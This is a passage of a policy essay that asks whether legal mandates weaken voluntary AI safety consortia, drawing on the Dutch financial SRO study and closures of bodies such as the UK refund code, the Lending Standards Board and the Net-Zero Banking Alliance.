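The fine's effect has at least two explanations, with different implications for companies. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe the popular one, motivational crowding, in which a payment or penalty replaces a sense of obligation. Parents who used to feel guilty about being late could now pay for the teacher's extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves put more weight on information. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and the fine showed them that the worst consequence was 10 shekels.

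The guilt explanation is hard to apply to a company, because boards and lawyers make many of its decisions and already think about costs. The engineers who do a consortium's work may be different. An engineer who volunteers to help a rival's staff with a dangerous jailbreak might stop if the company's legal department takes over all contact with outsiders. But the evidence from parents at ten Haifa day-care centres can't show this, because they had small sums at stake and saw the inconvenienced teacher in person. Even the result for parents depends on how the fine works. It did not recur in a French city that set higher fines for longer delays and richer parents, and could exclude repeat offenders.

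The information explanation applies more easily to companies, because a company can also learn that a penalty is smaller than it feared. California's maximum penalty is no more than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. A company that had worried about an unknown public or legal reaction to weak safety work might find that figure reassuring, but it might not, because it could still face lawsuits and bad publicity.

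In the Haifa study, ending the fine did not bring back the earlier behaviour. If voluntary AI safety work fell after a mandate for similar reasons, repealing the mandate might not restore it. That would matter if Congress overrode the state laws on AI safety and replaced them with something weaker.

### How a mandate can help

A legal minimum that every firm must meet can make free riding harder. A developer that spends money and time on safety may lose business to one that doesn't, so it may reasonably refuse to do more until its rivals do something. A mandate forces the least careful firms to spend some money and time on safety too.

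Making free riders contribute doesn't guarantee that a voluntary body will grow. In Andreoni's token game, players give less when others give more, so forcing free riders to give would reduce what the willing players add. A mandate crowds in voluntary work only if the compulsory work makes the voluntary work cheaper or more useful. Incident reporting might do this. A developer that must report incidents within 72 hours needs staff who can detect and describe them quickly. Once it has paid for those staff, sending a version of the report to other developers costs little extra.

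The second benefit is demand for help with compliance. New laws are often vague, and firms have to guess what regulators will accept. A consortium can help settle the best practices that the California and Illinois laws refer to, and its members can share the cost of interpreting a rule instead of each paying their own lawyers to do it. It has this advantage only if it knows more than the law firms and consultants who sell the same advice. Members will need less help once regulators publish detailed guidance or courts settle the main questions.

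The third is that the first law is rarely the last. In Fleckinger and Glachant's basic model, the regulator proposes the ideal law, so once it passes, firms have no further law to forestall. Real laws are usually compromises. In the invented example above, suppose legislators pass a law worth 6 to the public instead of 10. The regulator could still gain 4 by getting the ideal law, and would push hard enough for a 20% chance of success. If firms voluntarily raised the benefit to 8, that chance would fall to 10%. Firms would therefore still have a reason to act voluntarily, though a weaker one than before the first law.

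AI developers still face the threat of stricter regulation, because the FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws and have outsiders judge the largest developers' safeguards. A developer that dislikes outside review has a reason to support a credible voluntary alternative. But doing so is risky because, as Lyon pointed out, activists may use an industry's voluntary efforts as the starting point for stronger rules.

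### One company's decision to stay

These mechanisms come together when a company decides whether to renew its membership. It stays if:

**forestalling value + signal + information + compliance help > dues + disclosure risk**

Forestalling value is what the company expects to save by delaying or softening a law. The signal is the benefit of a better reputation. Information covers the warnings and technical advice the company receives from other members. Compliance help is the money it saves on meeting its legal duties. Dues include staff time as well as fees. Disclosure risk is the company's expected loss from its shared information reaching a regulator, a court or the public.

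Information can attract members even without a legal threat. Lyon noted that American governments often created voluntary environmental programmes when they lacked political support for a law. Companies joined mainly for implicit subsidies, such as free case studies and cheap access to consultants. But useful advice doesn't always bring companies in. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical to cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37%, which also saved Dow $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other companies to join similar projects, and all of them declined.

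A mandate may make it riskier for companies to share information, even if the consortium's rules stay the same. Before the mandate, a company that tells other members about a failed safeguard mostly risks embarrassment. Afterwards, the same message might be evidence that it broke the law. Legal protection for sharing keeps such information out of enforcement, lawsuits and public-records requests, but how much protection existing rules provide varies a good deal between industries.

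This example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates for the Frontier Model Forum or any other body. Five identical companies belong to a consortium. A mandate then removes the benefit of forestalling regulation, reduces the value of membership as a signal, and creates some demand for help with compliance. It doesn't change the value of shared information, because the law doesn't require companies to share warnings with one another.

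| Value to each company | Before the mandate | After, with legal protection | After, without legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forestalling value | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Information | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Compliance help | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dues | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Disclosure risk | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| **Net value of membership** | **+5** | **+1** | **−1** |

Before the mandate, each company gains 5 by belonging. After it, each gains only 1 if the law protects the information they share, and the companies stay. Without that protection, each loses 1 by belonging and should leave. Because the mandate is the same in both cases, whether the consortium survives depends only on the legal protection.

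That conclusion depends on the numbers. If the threat of a stricter law kept the forestalling value at 1 instead of 0, a company without legal protection would break even. If the threat kept it at 2, all five companies would stay even without protection. The equation leaves out motivational crowding because the day-care evidence offers no sensible way to estimate it for a company. If engineers lost their enthusiasm for helping rivals, the information value would fall and the consortium would be weaker than the table indicates.

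### When other companies leave

In the table, information is worth 3 whatever the other companies do. In practice, a consortium with fewer members has fewer warnings to share. If each company instead receives information worth 0.75 from every other member, a company in a consortium of five still receives 3 in total from the other four.

Suppose one company leaves after the mandate, with legal protection in place, perhaps because a new owner wants to cut costs. Each of the four remaining members receives information worth 2.25, for a total benefit of 0.5 + 2.25 + 1.5 = 4.25. The costs are still 3 + 1 = 4, so each member gains 0.25 and the consortium survives. If a second company leaves, the information value drops to 1.5 and the total benefit to 3.5. Each of the three remaining companies then loses 0.5 and has a reason to leave.

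The consortium was much less fragile before the mandate. Three members would each have gained 3.5, because the forestalling value and the signal covered the costs even with little information to share. So a consortium can keep all its members when a mandate starts and still collapse later, after an event unrelated to the law.

Dues could make this worse. Five members paying 3 each provide a budget of 15. If one leaves and the consortium keeps the same budget, each of the other four must pay 3.75. Each member's total cost then rises to 4.75, more than the benefit of 4.25, so a single departure is enough to end the consortium unless it cuts its spending straight away.

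Companies also differ in how much they learn. The developer with the best security team may discover most of the attacks and learn little from the other members. If what it learned were worth only 1.5, it would lose 0.5 by staying after the mandate, even with legal protection. The other four could continue without it, but only because the example treats every member's information as equally useful. Losing the company that finds most of the attacks would do more damage than losing an average one.

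Companies may also find it easier to start a consortium before a mandate than after it. Before the mandate, even the first company to join would have gained 2, if it could earn the forestalling value and signal on its own. After the mandate, a company with legal protection needs at least three other members before it benefits. Five companies that would all gain from a consortium might therefore never start one, because none would benefit from joining first. A consortium that companies formed when they feared a law may still benefit them after it passes, even if they could no longer start one.

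A member can also stay, read what the others send and share nothing, an option the equation leaves out. Suppose this removes its disclosure risk. Without legal protection, a silent member of a five-company consortium gains 2 after the mandate, while a member that shares loses 1. Silence is therefore better by 3, up from 1 before the mandate, when a company might have given up the difference to stay on good terms with the others.

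If all five companies stop sharing information, none of them receives any. The signal and compliance help are together worth 2, less than the dues of 3, so the companies should leave unless the dues fall. A consortium that no longer runs a sharing system needs less money, and if it cuts its dues to 1, each company gains 1 by staying. The consortium would then have the same five members as before the mandate and would provide a useful service explaining the law, but its members would not be warning each other about attacks.

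## What do statistical studies and experiments show?

In theory, a mandate could weaken a voluntary body or strengthen it, so evidence from other industries matters. Most of that evidence is about how firms behave as members of an industry body, and much less is about whether the body lasts. The most detailed study compares a body that had official duties with bodies that had none.

### Two kinds of body in one industry

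*Industry Self-regulation Under Government Intervention* (Mendoza, Dekker and Wielhouwer, 2019) studied all 8,655 Dutch financial intermediaries, firms that sell and advise on products such as mortgages and life insurance. In 2010 they could join the industry's self-regulatory organization (SRO), the Stichting Financiële Dienstverlening, and any of 16 trade associations. About 91% belonged to the SRO and 61% to at least one trade association.

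Intermediaries founded the SRO as a private organisation in 2006, but it also worked for the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM. It helped members with licences and ran the yearly self-assessment that every firm had to complete by law. It also had to report members that missed the deadline, deliberately gave false answers or seriously broke the rules. The trade associations had no such duty. Some lobbied for changes in the law, while others only certified quality standards.

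The researchers expected both the SRO and the trade associations to improve compliance, the SRO mainly through the threat of punishment and the trade associations mainly by encouraging firms to take voluntary steps.

They counted five such steps: requesting an audit, attending a workshop or training session, attending an information meeting, buying specialist written material and subscribing to a newsletter. The average firm took 1.47 of them. The data on violations came from the self-assessments, which the AFM's software checked against 12 regulations. The average firm broke 1.02 of these. Violations could include selling a product without the required licence or lacking a proper system for handling complaints.

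### How the mediation analysis works

Mediation analysis splits the link between membership and violations into two parts. The indirect part runs through voluntary actions: members take more of them, and firms that take more of them break fewer rules. The direct part is whatever link remains after the analysis accounts for those actions. It takes two regressions:

**log(expected voluntary actions) = *a* × membership + controls**

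**log(expected violations) = *c* × membership + *b* × voluntary actions + controls**

The direct link is *c* and the indirect link is *a* × *b*. Each kind of body has its own *a* and *c*. The controls are the firm's sales, its number of employees and the products it sells.

Trade association members took 53% more voluntary actions than similar non-members (*a* = 0.427), and SRO members took 16% more (*a* = 0.148). Each extra action was associated with 5% fewer violations (*b* = −0.051). Multiplying *a* by *b* gives an indirect link of −0.022 for the trade associations and −0.008 for the SRO. These products are useful for comparing the trade associations with the SRO but are not exact percentages, because *a* measures a proportional change in actions while *b* measures the effect of one more action.

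SRO members had 10% fewer violations than non-members who took the same number of voluntary actions (direct link, *c* = −0.107). Membership in the trade associations had no statistically significant direct link to violations.

Mendoza and colleagues then repeated the analysis on narrower groups of firms. In the table, a negative number means fewer violations, and "n.s." means not statistically significant at the 5% level.

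| Firms compared | Number of firms | SRO, direct | SRO, indirect | Trade associations, direct | Trade associations, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 8,655 | −0.107 | −0.008 | 0.047 (n.s.) | −0.022 |
| Firms in no more than one trade association | 7,078 | −0.110 | −0.009 | 0.023 (n.s.) | −0.017 |
| Firms that did not belong to both kinds of body | 3,695 | −0.209 | −0.017 | −0.197 | −0.032 |
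| Firms with 2009 data, adjusting for their behaviour that year | 7,793 | −0.148 | 0.000 (n.s.) | −0.045 (n.s.) | −0.007 |
| Firms that started in 2010 | 862 | −0.037 (n.s.) | −0.013 (n.s.) | 0.090 (n.s.) | −0.054 |

The indirect link for trade associations appears in every row, and the direct link for the SRO appears in all but the last. This broadly supports the researchers' theory that trade associations and SROs work differently.

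### How much difference membership made

Trade association membership is indirectly linked to fewer violations through voluntary actions, and this link is well supported statistically but small. In another test, the researchers paired members with non-members that matched them on every other measured characteristic. Members took 0.408 more voluntary actions on average. Each action is associated with roughly 5% fewer violations, so membership corresponds to about 2% fewer, or one fewer violation for every 50 or so firms. The total number of violations did not differ significantly between members and non-members.

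Mendoza and colleagues count a body as effective if either its direct or its indirect link is favourable. Trade associations qualify because their indirect link is favourable, but in the full sample their direct link was slightly unfavourable and roughly cancelled it out. It would therefore be misleading to say simply that their members broke fewer rules.

The SRO's result was larger. In a similar test that paired members with non-members, SRO members broke 0.183 fewer rules on average, or about one fewer for every five or six firms. They also took 0.136 fewer voluntary actions on average, although in the full sample SRO members took more than non-members.

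That reversal may have a less worrying explanation than crowding out. The study counted only voluntary actions that involved third parties, and left out anything the SRO or a trade association provided. A firm that got its information from the SRO had less reason to buy a guide or subscribe to a newsletter elsewhere, so its count would fall even if it cared just as much about following the rules.

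The third row of the table is the most relevant to voluntary consortia. It leaves out the 4,960 firms that belonged to both kinds of body, so it compares firms in only one kind with firms in neither. The two direct links were almost identical, at −0.209 and −0.197. Adding the indirect links gives about 20% fewer violations for members of either kind, whether the body had no official duties or reported its members to the regulator.

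One possible reason is that the two kinds of body were substitutes, so joining a trade association might help a firm outside the SRO but add little for a firm already in it. The researchers did not test this directly, and the comparison rests on only about 300 firms that belonged to a trade association but not the SRO. Those firms had passed up a discount on their licence fees, so they may have been unusual in other ways.

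### Was it the threat of punishment?

Mendoza and colleagues interpret the SRO's direct link as a sign that government involvement makes a body rely more on deterrence. But firms outside the SRO also had reason to fear the regulator. DutchNews' *AFM withdraws 27 financial service licences* (2009) reported that the AFM withdrew the licences of 27 firms that did not belong to the SRO and fined nine firms that had not completed their self-assessments. AFM officials called the number of expulsions from the SRO negligible.

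Practical help could explain the direct link just as well. The SRO helped its members with licences, and selling a product without the right licence was one of the violations the study might count. The SRO also ran the self-assessment for its members, while the AFM ran it for everyone else. If SRO staff explained the questions better than the AFM did, their members might have made fewer mistakes on the form without treating customers any differently. The AFM could audit the answers and punish fraud, which should have limited lying but would have done little to prevent honest mistakes.

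There was also only one SRO, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the government's role from the effects of the SRO's other features. For example, the SRO mostly communicated through standard letters, whereas the trade associations ran forums where members asked each other questions. Trade association members might have taken more voluntary steps because of these forums, regardless of the government's role.

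Firms also chose which bodies to join. Matching can adjust for differences in size, sales and products, but not for how conscientious a firm's owner is. Adjusting for a firm's behaviour in 2009 helps with this problem, and the main results held when the researchers did so, though the trade associations' indirect link shrank to −0.007. The researchers say they cannot confirm cause and effect.

Even if the links are causal, they may not carry over to AI. The typical firm in the Dutch study had two or three full-time employees, judging by the average of the logged figures. A workshop could easily teach such a firm about a rule it had never heard of. Google and Microsoft have large legal departments and are unlikely to break a safety law out of ignorance. They would gain more from another developer's warning about an attack, but the study did not measure that kind of exchange.

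### Why the Dutch SRO closed

The SRO began to wind down in 2011 and stopped operating in 2012. Mendoza and colleagues do not explain why, and the cause remains unclear.

A shortage of members is an unlikely explanation, since 91% of the industry belonged in 2010. The researchers suggest that the likely reason for this high membership was a discount on licence fees, which probably mattered more than enthusiasm for the SRO. The discount offset part of the dues, so firms could have found it worthwhile to stay even if they valued little else that the SRO did.

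The self-assessment was already compulsory, and that mandate gave the SRO the job of running it. The closure is therefore also not a case of a mandate crowding out voluntary work.

But the arrangement also made the SRO easy to replace. The AFM already ran the same self-assessment for non-members, so it could have taken over the rest without creating a new system. A body that depends on delegated work can lose its purpose when the regulator takes that work back, even if it has many members. Whether this happened to the Dutch SRO is unknown, and the regulator may have had little to do with the decision.

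The closure at least shows that nearly universal membership and a good compliance record do not guarantee survival. Judged by its membership, the SRO would have looked secure in 2010, a year before it started to close.

### Does a voluntary body need the power to punish?

Researchers disagree about whether industry bodies can improve members' conduct without sanctions. Many economists think they can't. Careless firms may join to hide their poor records, and other members may free ride on the industry's better reputation. On this view, a body has to be able to detect and punish bad conduct.

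Mendoza and colleagues cite three earlier studies as evidence that the power to inspect and punish makes self-regulation effective: King and Lenox (2000), Lenox and Nash (2003), and Short and Toffel (2010). King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme.

The opposing view, which the researchers call institutionalist, is that shared norms, peer pressure and the spread of good practice can also change what firms do. The Dutch trade associations offer limited support for this view. Their members took more voluntary actions in every comparison, but those extra actions went with only a small fall in violations.

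A legal threat can also substitute for a voluntary body's own sanctions. Mendoza and colleagues cite qualitative work by Héritier and Eckert (2008), who found that the threat of tighter rules can make self-regulation more effective. This fits the finding by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett that American firms cut toxic releases more in states with more conservationists. Héritier and Eckert's finding also suggests that a voluntary body might be most effective just before a mandate. If so, part of any decline afterwards would be a return to normal.

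The economists' argument is a reason to doubt that membership in the Frontier Model Forum alone makes a developer safer, because the Forum has no published penalties. Its entry requirements should keep out some careless firms, but they do less about a member that becomes careless after joining. Under a mandate, regulators could punish that member directly. The Forum could then concentrate on advice and warnings, which depend less on punishment.

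### Firms' conduct is not the same as a body's survival

The Dutch data cover thousands of firms, which is plenty for studying how members behave. But a study of survival has to count organizations, and the sample contains only one SRO and 16 trade associations, which is far too few. The study also measures conduct at a single time, controlling for the previous year's conduct. As far as Mendoza and colleagues knew in 2019, no earlier study had compared different levels of government involvement within one industry at the same time.

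The trade associations show that voluntary bodies can coexist with an official one. 61% of firms paid to join a trade association even though the SRO was available, and nearly all of those firms also belonged to the SRO. But the study has no figures from before the SRO began in 2006, so it can't show whether trade association membership rose or fell afterward.

To learn whether mandates end voluntary bodies, researchers would need to follow many bodies for several years before and after a change in law, alongside similar bodies that the law did not affect. Suppose members' contributions fell by 30% in the affected bodies and by 20% in the others over the same years. The mandate would then account for about 10 percentage points of the fall, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers who looked only at the affected bodies would attribute the whole 30%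 fall to the mandate, three times its actual effect.

If the AFM kept comparable records after 2012, researchers could also test whether the SRO's closure mattered by checking whether violations rose more among former members than among firms that had never joined. A larger rise among former members would suggest that the SRO had been doing something the regulator did not replace. If there was no difference, the industry probably lost little when the SRO closed.

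## Which voluntary bodies have closed, and was regulation the cause?

Without a study that follows many voluntary bodies through a change in the law, the evidence on survival has to come from individual cases. A closure that follows a mandate may have had another cause, so it helps to ask the same three questions each time:

- **Coverage.** Did the law require the same work that the voluntary body did?
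- **Timing.** Did the closure, or the members' withdrawal, come after the law?
- **Stated reason.** What explanation did the body or its members give?

None of the answers is conclusive by itself. A law can cover the same subject as a voluntary body but leave out most of the body's work. Members who know a law is coming may leave before it takes effect. Stated reasons tend to be flattering, since a closing body would rather say it finished its work than admit nobody wanted to fund it. For the Dutch SRO, even a stated reason is missing.

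### A code that closed on the day the law began

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money to an account the criminal controls. British victims used to bear most of these losses because they had approved the payments. The consumer group Which? made a formal complaint about this in 2016, and a voluntary code followed in May 2019, according to Which?'s *New rules for bank transfer fraud reimbursement from 2024*.

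Ten payment firms signed the code, including some of the largest high street banks. They promised to detect and prevent fraud, and to refund victims who were not to blame. The Lending Standards Board (LSB), an independent body that lenders chose to register with, checked whether the firms kept these promises. In June 2021 it warned all the signatories to make their refunds more consistent.

The code seems to have worked fairly well for the signatories' customers. The Lending Standards Board's *CRM Code for Authorised Push Payment fraud winds down* says that these customers got back 73% of their losses in 2023, compared with a rate of 23% in 2018, before the code existed. The average loss per case fell from £4,200 to £1,600. The LSB chose these figures for an announcement praising its own scheme, and they don't rule out other causes, such as better fraud detection technology.

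The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) credits the code with better treatment of customers, but its main criticism is that protection was still inconsistent and some firms were not taking enough action. The regulator also wanted the bank that received the stolen money to pay half of each refund. This would work only if every relevant firm took part, which a voluntary code could not require.

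The answers to all three questions suggest that the mandate caused the code to close. The law required refunds for the same groups of customers, the code closed on the day compulsory refunds began (7 October 2024), and the LSB gave the new rules as its reason. The regulator had said more than a year earlier that it expected the code to last until the rules took effect.

But the law replaced only part of the code. It contained no specific duties to detect or prevent fraud. It also let firms deduct up to £100 from a claim and capped refunds at £85,000, while the code did neither. The regulator expected firms to prevent more fraud on their own once they had to refund victims. Emma Lovell, the LSB's chief executive, warned that customers might suffer more harm without explicit prevention duties.

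Early evidence favours the regulator. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that fraud fell materially and that the benefits of the new policies exceeded their costs in the short term. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), the evaluation found that losses through Faster Payments, the British system for near-instant bank transfers, fell by about 21% and the refund rate rose from 54% to 65%.

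Some fraud may also have moved to international payments or cryptocurrency transfers, which the rules do not cover, according to the evaluation. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims recovered 88% of their losses on claims covered by the rules in the first 18 months. But the rules covered only 301,500 of the 438,300 claims consumers made, so the 88% is not directly comparable with the code's 73%. Still, the voluntary prevention duties ended without the rise in losses that Lovell had feared, at least on the payments the evaluators measured.

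### The overseer closes too

The LSB stayed open after the code ended because it also oversaw two sets of lending standards, one for personal customers and one for businesses, that went beyond what the law required. Within about a year it had lost those standards too.

Regulation clearly replaced the Lending Standards Board's (LSB) personal standards. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, introduced the Consumer Duty, a general requirement to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The LSB found considerable overlap with its own standards and retired them on 31 March 2025, as *LSB’s Standards of Lending Practice for personal customers to be retired* explains. Firms told the LSB that they still wanted help meeting the Duty, so it planned to offer guidance and benchmarking instead. In theory, a mandate should create this kind of demand for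 compliance help. The demand was not enough to keep the LSB open, and it announced its closure less than three months after retiring the standards, although that gave it little time to build a new service.

The largest high street banks withdrew from the business standards in 2024 and 2025, citing the Consumer Duty. This is more surprising, because the Duty didn't replace those standards. According to the Lending Standards Board's *Mind the Gap* (2025), the FCA never designed the Duty for lending to small businesses, and much of that lending lies outside its remit.

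Santander UK gave notice before the refund rules began. City A.M.'s *Santander UK to quit lending standards body over risk of regulatory confusion* quotes the bank's argument that the Consumer Duty and the coming refund rules would "supersede the existing voluntary industry standards". Santander also complained that duplicate standards could confuse staff and customers. Ulster Bank left the business standards on 1 April 2025. Its *LSB Partnership* notice assured customers that the decision would not affect how the bank treated them.

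Banks may have used the Duty partly as an excuse to leave the LSB. The LSB's latest review of the business standards had found 102 failures to comply, an average of 6.4 for each registered firm, and a bank might prefer not to pay for such scrutiny. The LSB also blames economic pressure and political enthusiasm for deregulation, but its account is hardly neutral because these banks had just left it. A bank that had rebuilt its procedures around the Duty could also reasonably want to use them for every customer instead of training staff in a second system.

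After the largest banks left, smaller firms still saw the value of registration but struggled to justify it without them, LSB chair Ken Scott said in Credit Connect's *Lending Standards Board announces closure* (2025). Some specialist lenders were still signing up in 2024 and 2025, but they could not make up for the losses, and the LSB closed on 31 October 2025. A few departures had made membership less worthwhile for everyone else, much as in the invented consortium of five companies, except that here the largest members left first.

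FCA recognition didn't keep the banks signed up to the business standards. The standards were one of only four industry codes the FCA had recognised, but a bank faced no legal penalty for leaving them. The banks also didn't seem worried about their reputations, although most small businesses in a survey for the LSB said they would be more likely to choose a registered lender. People often say this in surveys and then choose a bank for other reasons.

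The law did not take over the LSB's oversight of business lending, but it gave the banks a respectable reason to stop paying for it. Asking only whether the law covered the same work would therefore have given the wrong answer here. An AI developer that wanted to leave the Frontier Model Forum could similarly say that it already reports incidents to California, and few outsiders would know how little those reports overlap with the Forum's warnings.

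### Disbanding when the work is done

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) closed with much less argument. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, created it in 2015 to recommend how companies should tell investors about financial risks from climate change. According to Finextra's *FSB publishes annual progress report on climate-related disclosures*, the task force's 30 members came from investors, insurers, large companies, accounting firms and credit rating agencies. They finished their voluntary recommendations in 2017 and then reported on how many companies followed them.

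In 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board, part of the IFRS Foundation, published disclosure standards that the foundation says fully incorporate the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The Task Force issued its last status report on 12 October and disbanded. According to a notice on its website, it had "fulfilled its remit" and the IFRS Foundation would take over its monitoring.

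The claim is convincing because a single named successor took over both parts of the Task Force's work, the standards and the monitoring. Companies could also keep using the original recommendations. By contrast, no one took over the British refund code's prevention rules or the LSB's checks on business lending.

The Task Force is weaker evidence about the effect of mandates, because the new standards are not themselves a law and bind companies only where a government or market authority adopts them. It also differed from a consortium in that public authorities created it and ended it. Business leaders served on it, but their companies, unlike the Frontier Model Forum's members, could not choose to keep it going because it was useful or close it to save money.

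### Dropping promises before they count

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation survived the introduction of a law, but its largest members had reduced their commitments by then. Online platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and researchers signed a strengthened version on 16 June 2022. According to the code's Transparency Centre, they drafted it intending it to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Act, which also became law in 2022, requires the largest platforms to manage the risks their services create for society.

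In January 2025, shortly before the change of status, the platforms submitted new lists of commitments they would accept. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that studies online political debate, calculated that the platforms had cut their commitments by 31%. YouTube, Google Search, Google's advertising service, LinkedIn and Bing dropped every commitment to work with fact-checkers. In February, the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) announced that the code would become a benchmark for judging whether platforms comply with the Act. The new status took effect on 1 July.

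Membership figures would not have shown the change. The code grew from 34 signatories in June 2022 to 40 in January 2025, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, but at the end of that period the platforms cut their promises by almost a third.

The timing suggests that the coming legal role encouraged the cuts. A platform that broke a voluntary promise already risked bad publicity, and after July 2025 the breach could also count against it when the Commission assessed its compliance. January was therefore a low-risk time to withdraw any promise it did not expect to keep.

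Politics and business strategy are at least as plausible causes as the new legal status. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* links the withdrawals to wider doubts about fact-checking and to a planned move towards "community notes", which are corrections written by users. It also notes that the platforms had chosen to bring a separate code on online hate speech under the same Act. If legal status alone had driven them away, they would presumably have resisted that code too. Perhaps the platforms had already lost interest in fact-checking, and the new status only forced them to say so by a certain date.

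X's withdrawal is even harder to explain. It left the whole code in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company and the Act had become law, but before the code had any role under the Act. Agence Europe mentions the change of ownership but gives no reason from X. The Act came before the withdrawal and so could have been a cause, but a new owner who disliked content moderation might have withdrawn anyway.

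The code kept operating after the conversion, and the European Commission has published a further round of reports from signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. The code therefore counts as a conversion, though it lost content just beforehand.

AI developers could face the same temptation. The more regulators rely on the industry best practices mentioned in the California and Illinois laws, the more reason the Forum's members have to agree on modest ones. Commitments may therefore weaken in the months before a mandate begins, and a study that starts when the mandate does would miss the change.

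### When the threat of a law fades

Voluntary bodies also close when no mandate arrives. In the late 1990s, when Congress and federal agencies were considering stricter privacy rules, American companies set up several groups to regulate their own handling of personal data. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) reviewed the leading schemes from 1997 to 2007, including the Individual Reference Services Group, the Privacy Leadership Initiative and the Online Privacy Alliance. Most of the industry's self-regulatory organisations had disappeared by 2011, according to the World Privacy Forum, the advocacy group that published the report.

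Dixon blamed the loss of political pressure. The World Privacy Forum quotes her as saying that such schemes "have been erected quickly and have faded after regulatory threats fade". Congress had passed no general privacy law to replace them. This fits the theory that companies join partly to forestall regulation, since they lose that motive whether a law passes or everyone agrees that none is coming.

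The pattern doesn't prove that companies left for this reason. The technology crash of 2000 and 2001 also cut many firms' budgets, and some groups may have closed for lack of money. Gellman and Dixon were critics of self-regulation and treated any group's disappearance as a failure. That is reasonable when nothing replaces the group, but the climate task force would also count as a failure, though it closed because another organisation had adopted its work.

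The defeat of a bill could be as dangerous for AI bodies as its passage. If Congress dropped the FRONTIER Act and overrode the state laws without replacing them, the Forum's members would have less regulation to forestall, and its survival would depend more on whether their warnings to one another were worth the effort.

### Lawsuits and political pressure

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media faced neither a regulatory mandate nor a fading threat of regulation. The World Federation of Advertisers founded it in 2019. The federation described its purpose as giving advertisers voluntary tools to avoid accidentally paying for harmful content, according to The Current's *‘A dangerous precedent’* (2024). X accused the alliance of organising an illegal boycott that cost the platform billions of dollars in revenue.

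A congressional committee held a hearing in July 2024 on alleged collusion in the alliance (SiliconANGLE, *Advertising coalition disbands after lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X*, 2024). On 6 August, X sued the federation and four of its members, Unilever, Mars, CVS Health and Orsted, accusing them of breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between companies that limit competition (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2024). Two days later, the federation said that the alliance would stop work because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024).

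No court had ruled on X's claims by then. A federal judge later dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble because the case had no connection with Texas, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*. The judge did not decide whether the advertisers had broken the law. The cost of defending itself was apparently enough to close the alliance, regardless of its chances of winning.

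Lack of money can't fully explain the closure, since Unilever and Mars could have paid the alliance's lawyers. But they had been sued too, and continuing the alliance might have made their own defence harder. A safety consortium with rich members can also be financially weak, because those members decide whether to support it financially. Coordination between AI developers could raise antitrust questions too.

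The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its members before it closed. Banks launched it in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative and pledged to cut the emissions from their lending and investments. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that it had nearly 150 members at its peak and began to lose them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the election. American banks left first, then Canadian ones. Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025).

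In August 2025 the alliance's leaders proposed replacing membership with published guidance. According to UNEP FI, they called this the most appropriate way to continue supporting banks, but many large banks had already left. The remaining members agreed, and the alliance ceased operations on 3 October. Its guidance stayed public, and ESG Dive (2025) reported that banks would spend the next six to twelve months working out how to continue the work.

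The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a sister organisation to the banks' alliance, avoided closure by loosening its membership requirements. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left. In October it announced that it would no longer require members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero emissions by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). Although the initiative survived and the banks' alliance did not, members of both gave up the shared commitment they had joined to make.

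### Finished work or lost interest

The table applies the three questions to each case. It lists the LSB and the refund code separately because they closed a year apart and for different reasons.

| Body or code | Did a law cover the same work? | Did closure or withdrawal follow the law? | Reason given | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK refund code, closed 2024 | Refunds, but not prevention or detection | Yes, on the day it took effect | New refund rules | A mandate replaced it |
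| Lending Standards Board, closed 2025 | Personal lending and refunds, but not most business lending | Yes, over the following two years | Banks cited the Consumer Duty; the LSB cited the banks' departure | Members lost interest, with a mandate as a reason or excuse |
| Climate disclosure task force, closed 2023 | Yes, where authorities adopt the new standards | It followed the standards | Remit fulfilled | The work was done |
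| EU disinformation code, converted 2025 | Partly | Cuts came after the Act but before the code's new status | None from X; other platforms were turning away from fact-checking | Conversion, after members reduced their promises |
| US privacy groups, mostly gone by 2011 | No general privacy law | No | Critics blamed the fading threat of regulation | Members probably lost interest |
| Global Alliance for Responsible Media, closed 2024 | No | No | Cost of X's lawsuit | Legal pressure |
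| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, closed 2025 | No | No | Guidance would serve banks better than membership | Members left under political pressure |

The best evidence of whether a body finished its work or lost its members' interest is whether it had a successor and when its members left. The organisers of a body that has finished its work usually know in advance who will take over, and its members stay until the end. Members who lose interest leave before the leaders start looking for a new purpose, as happened at the LSB and the banking alliance.

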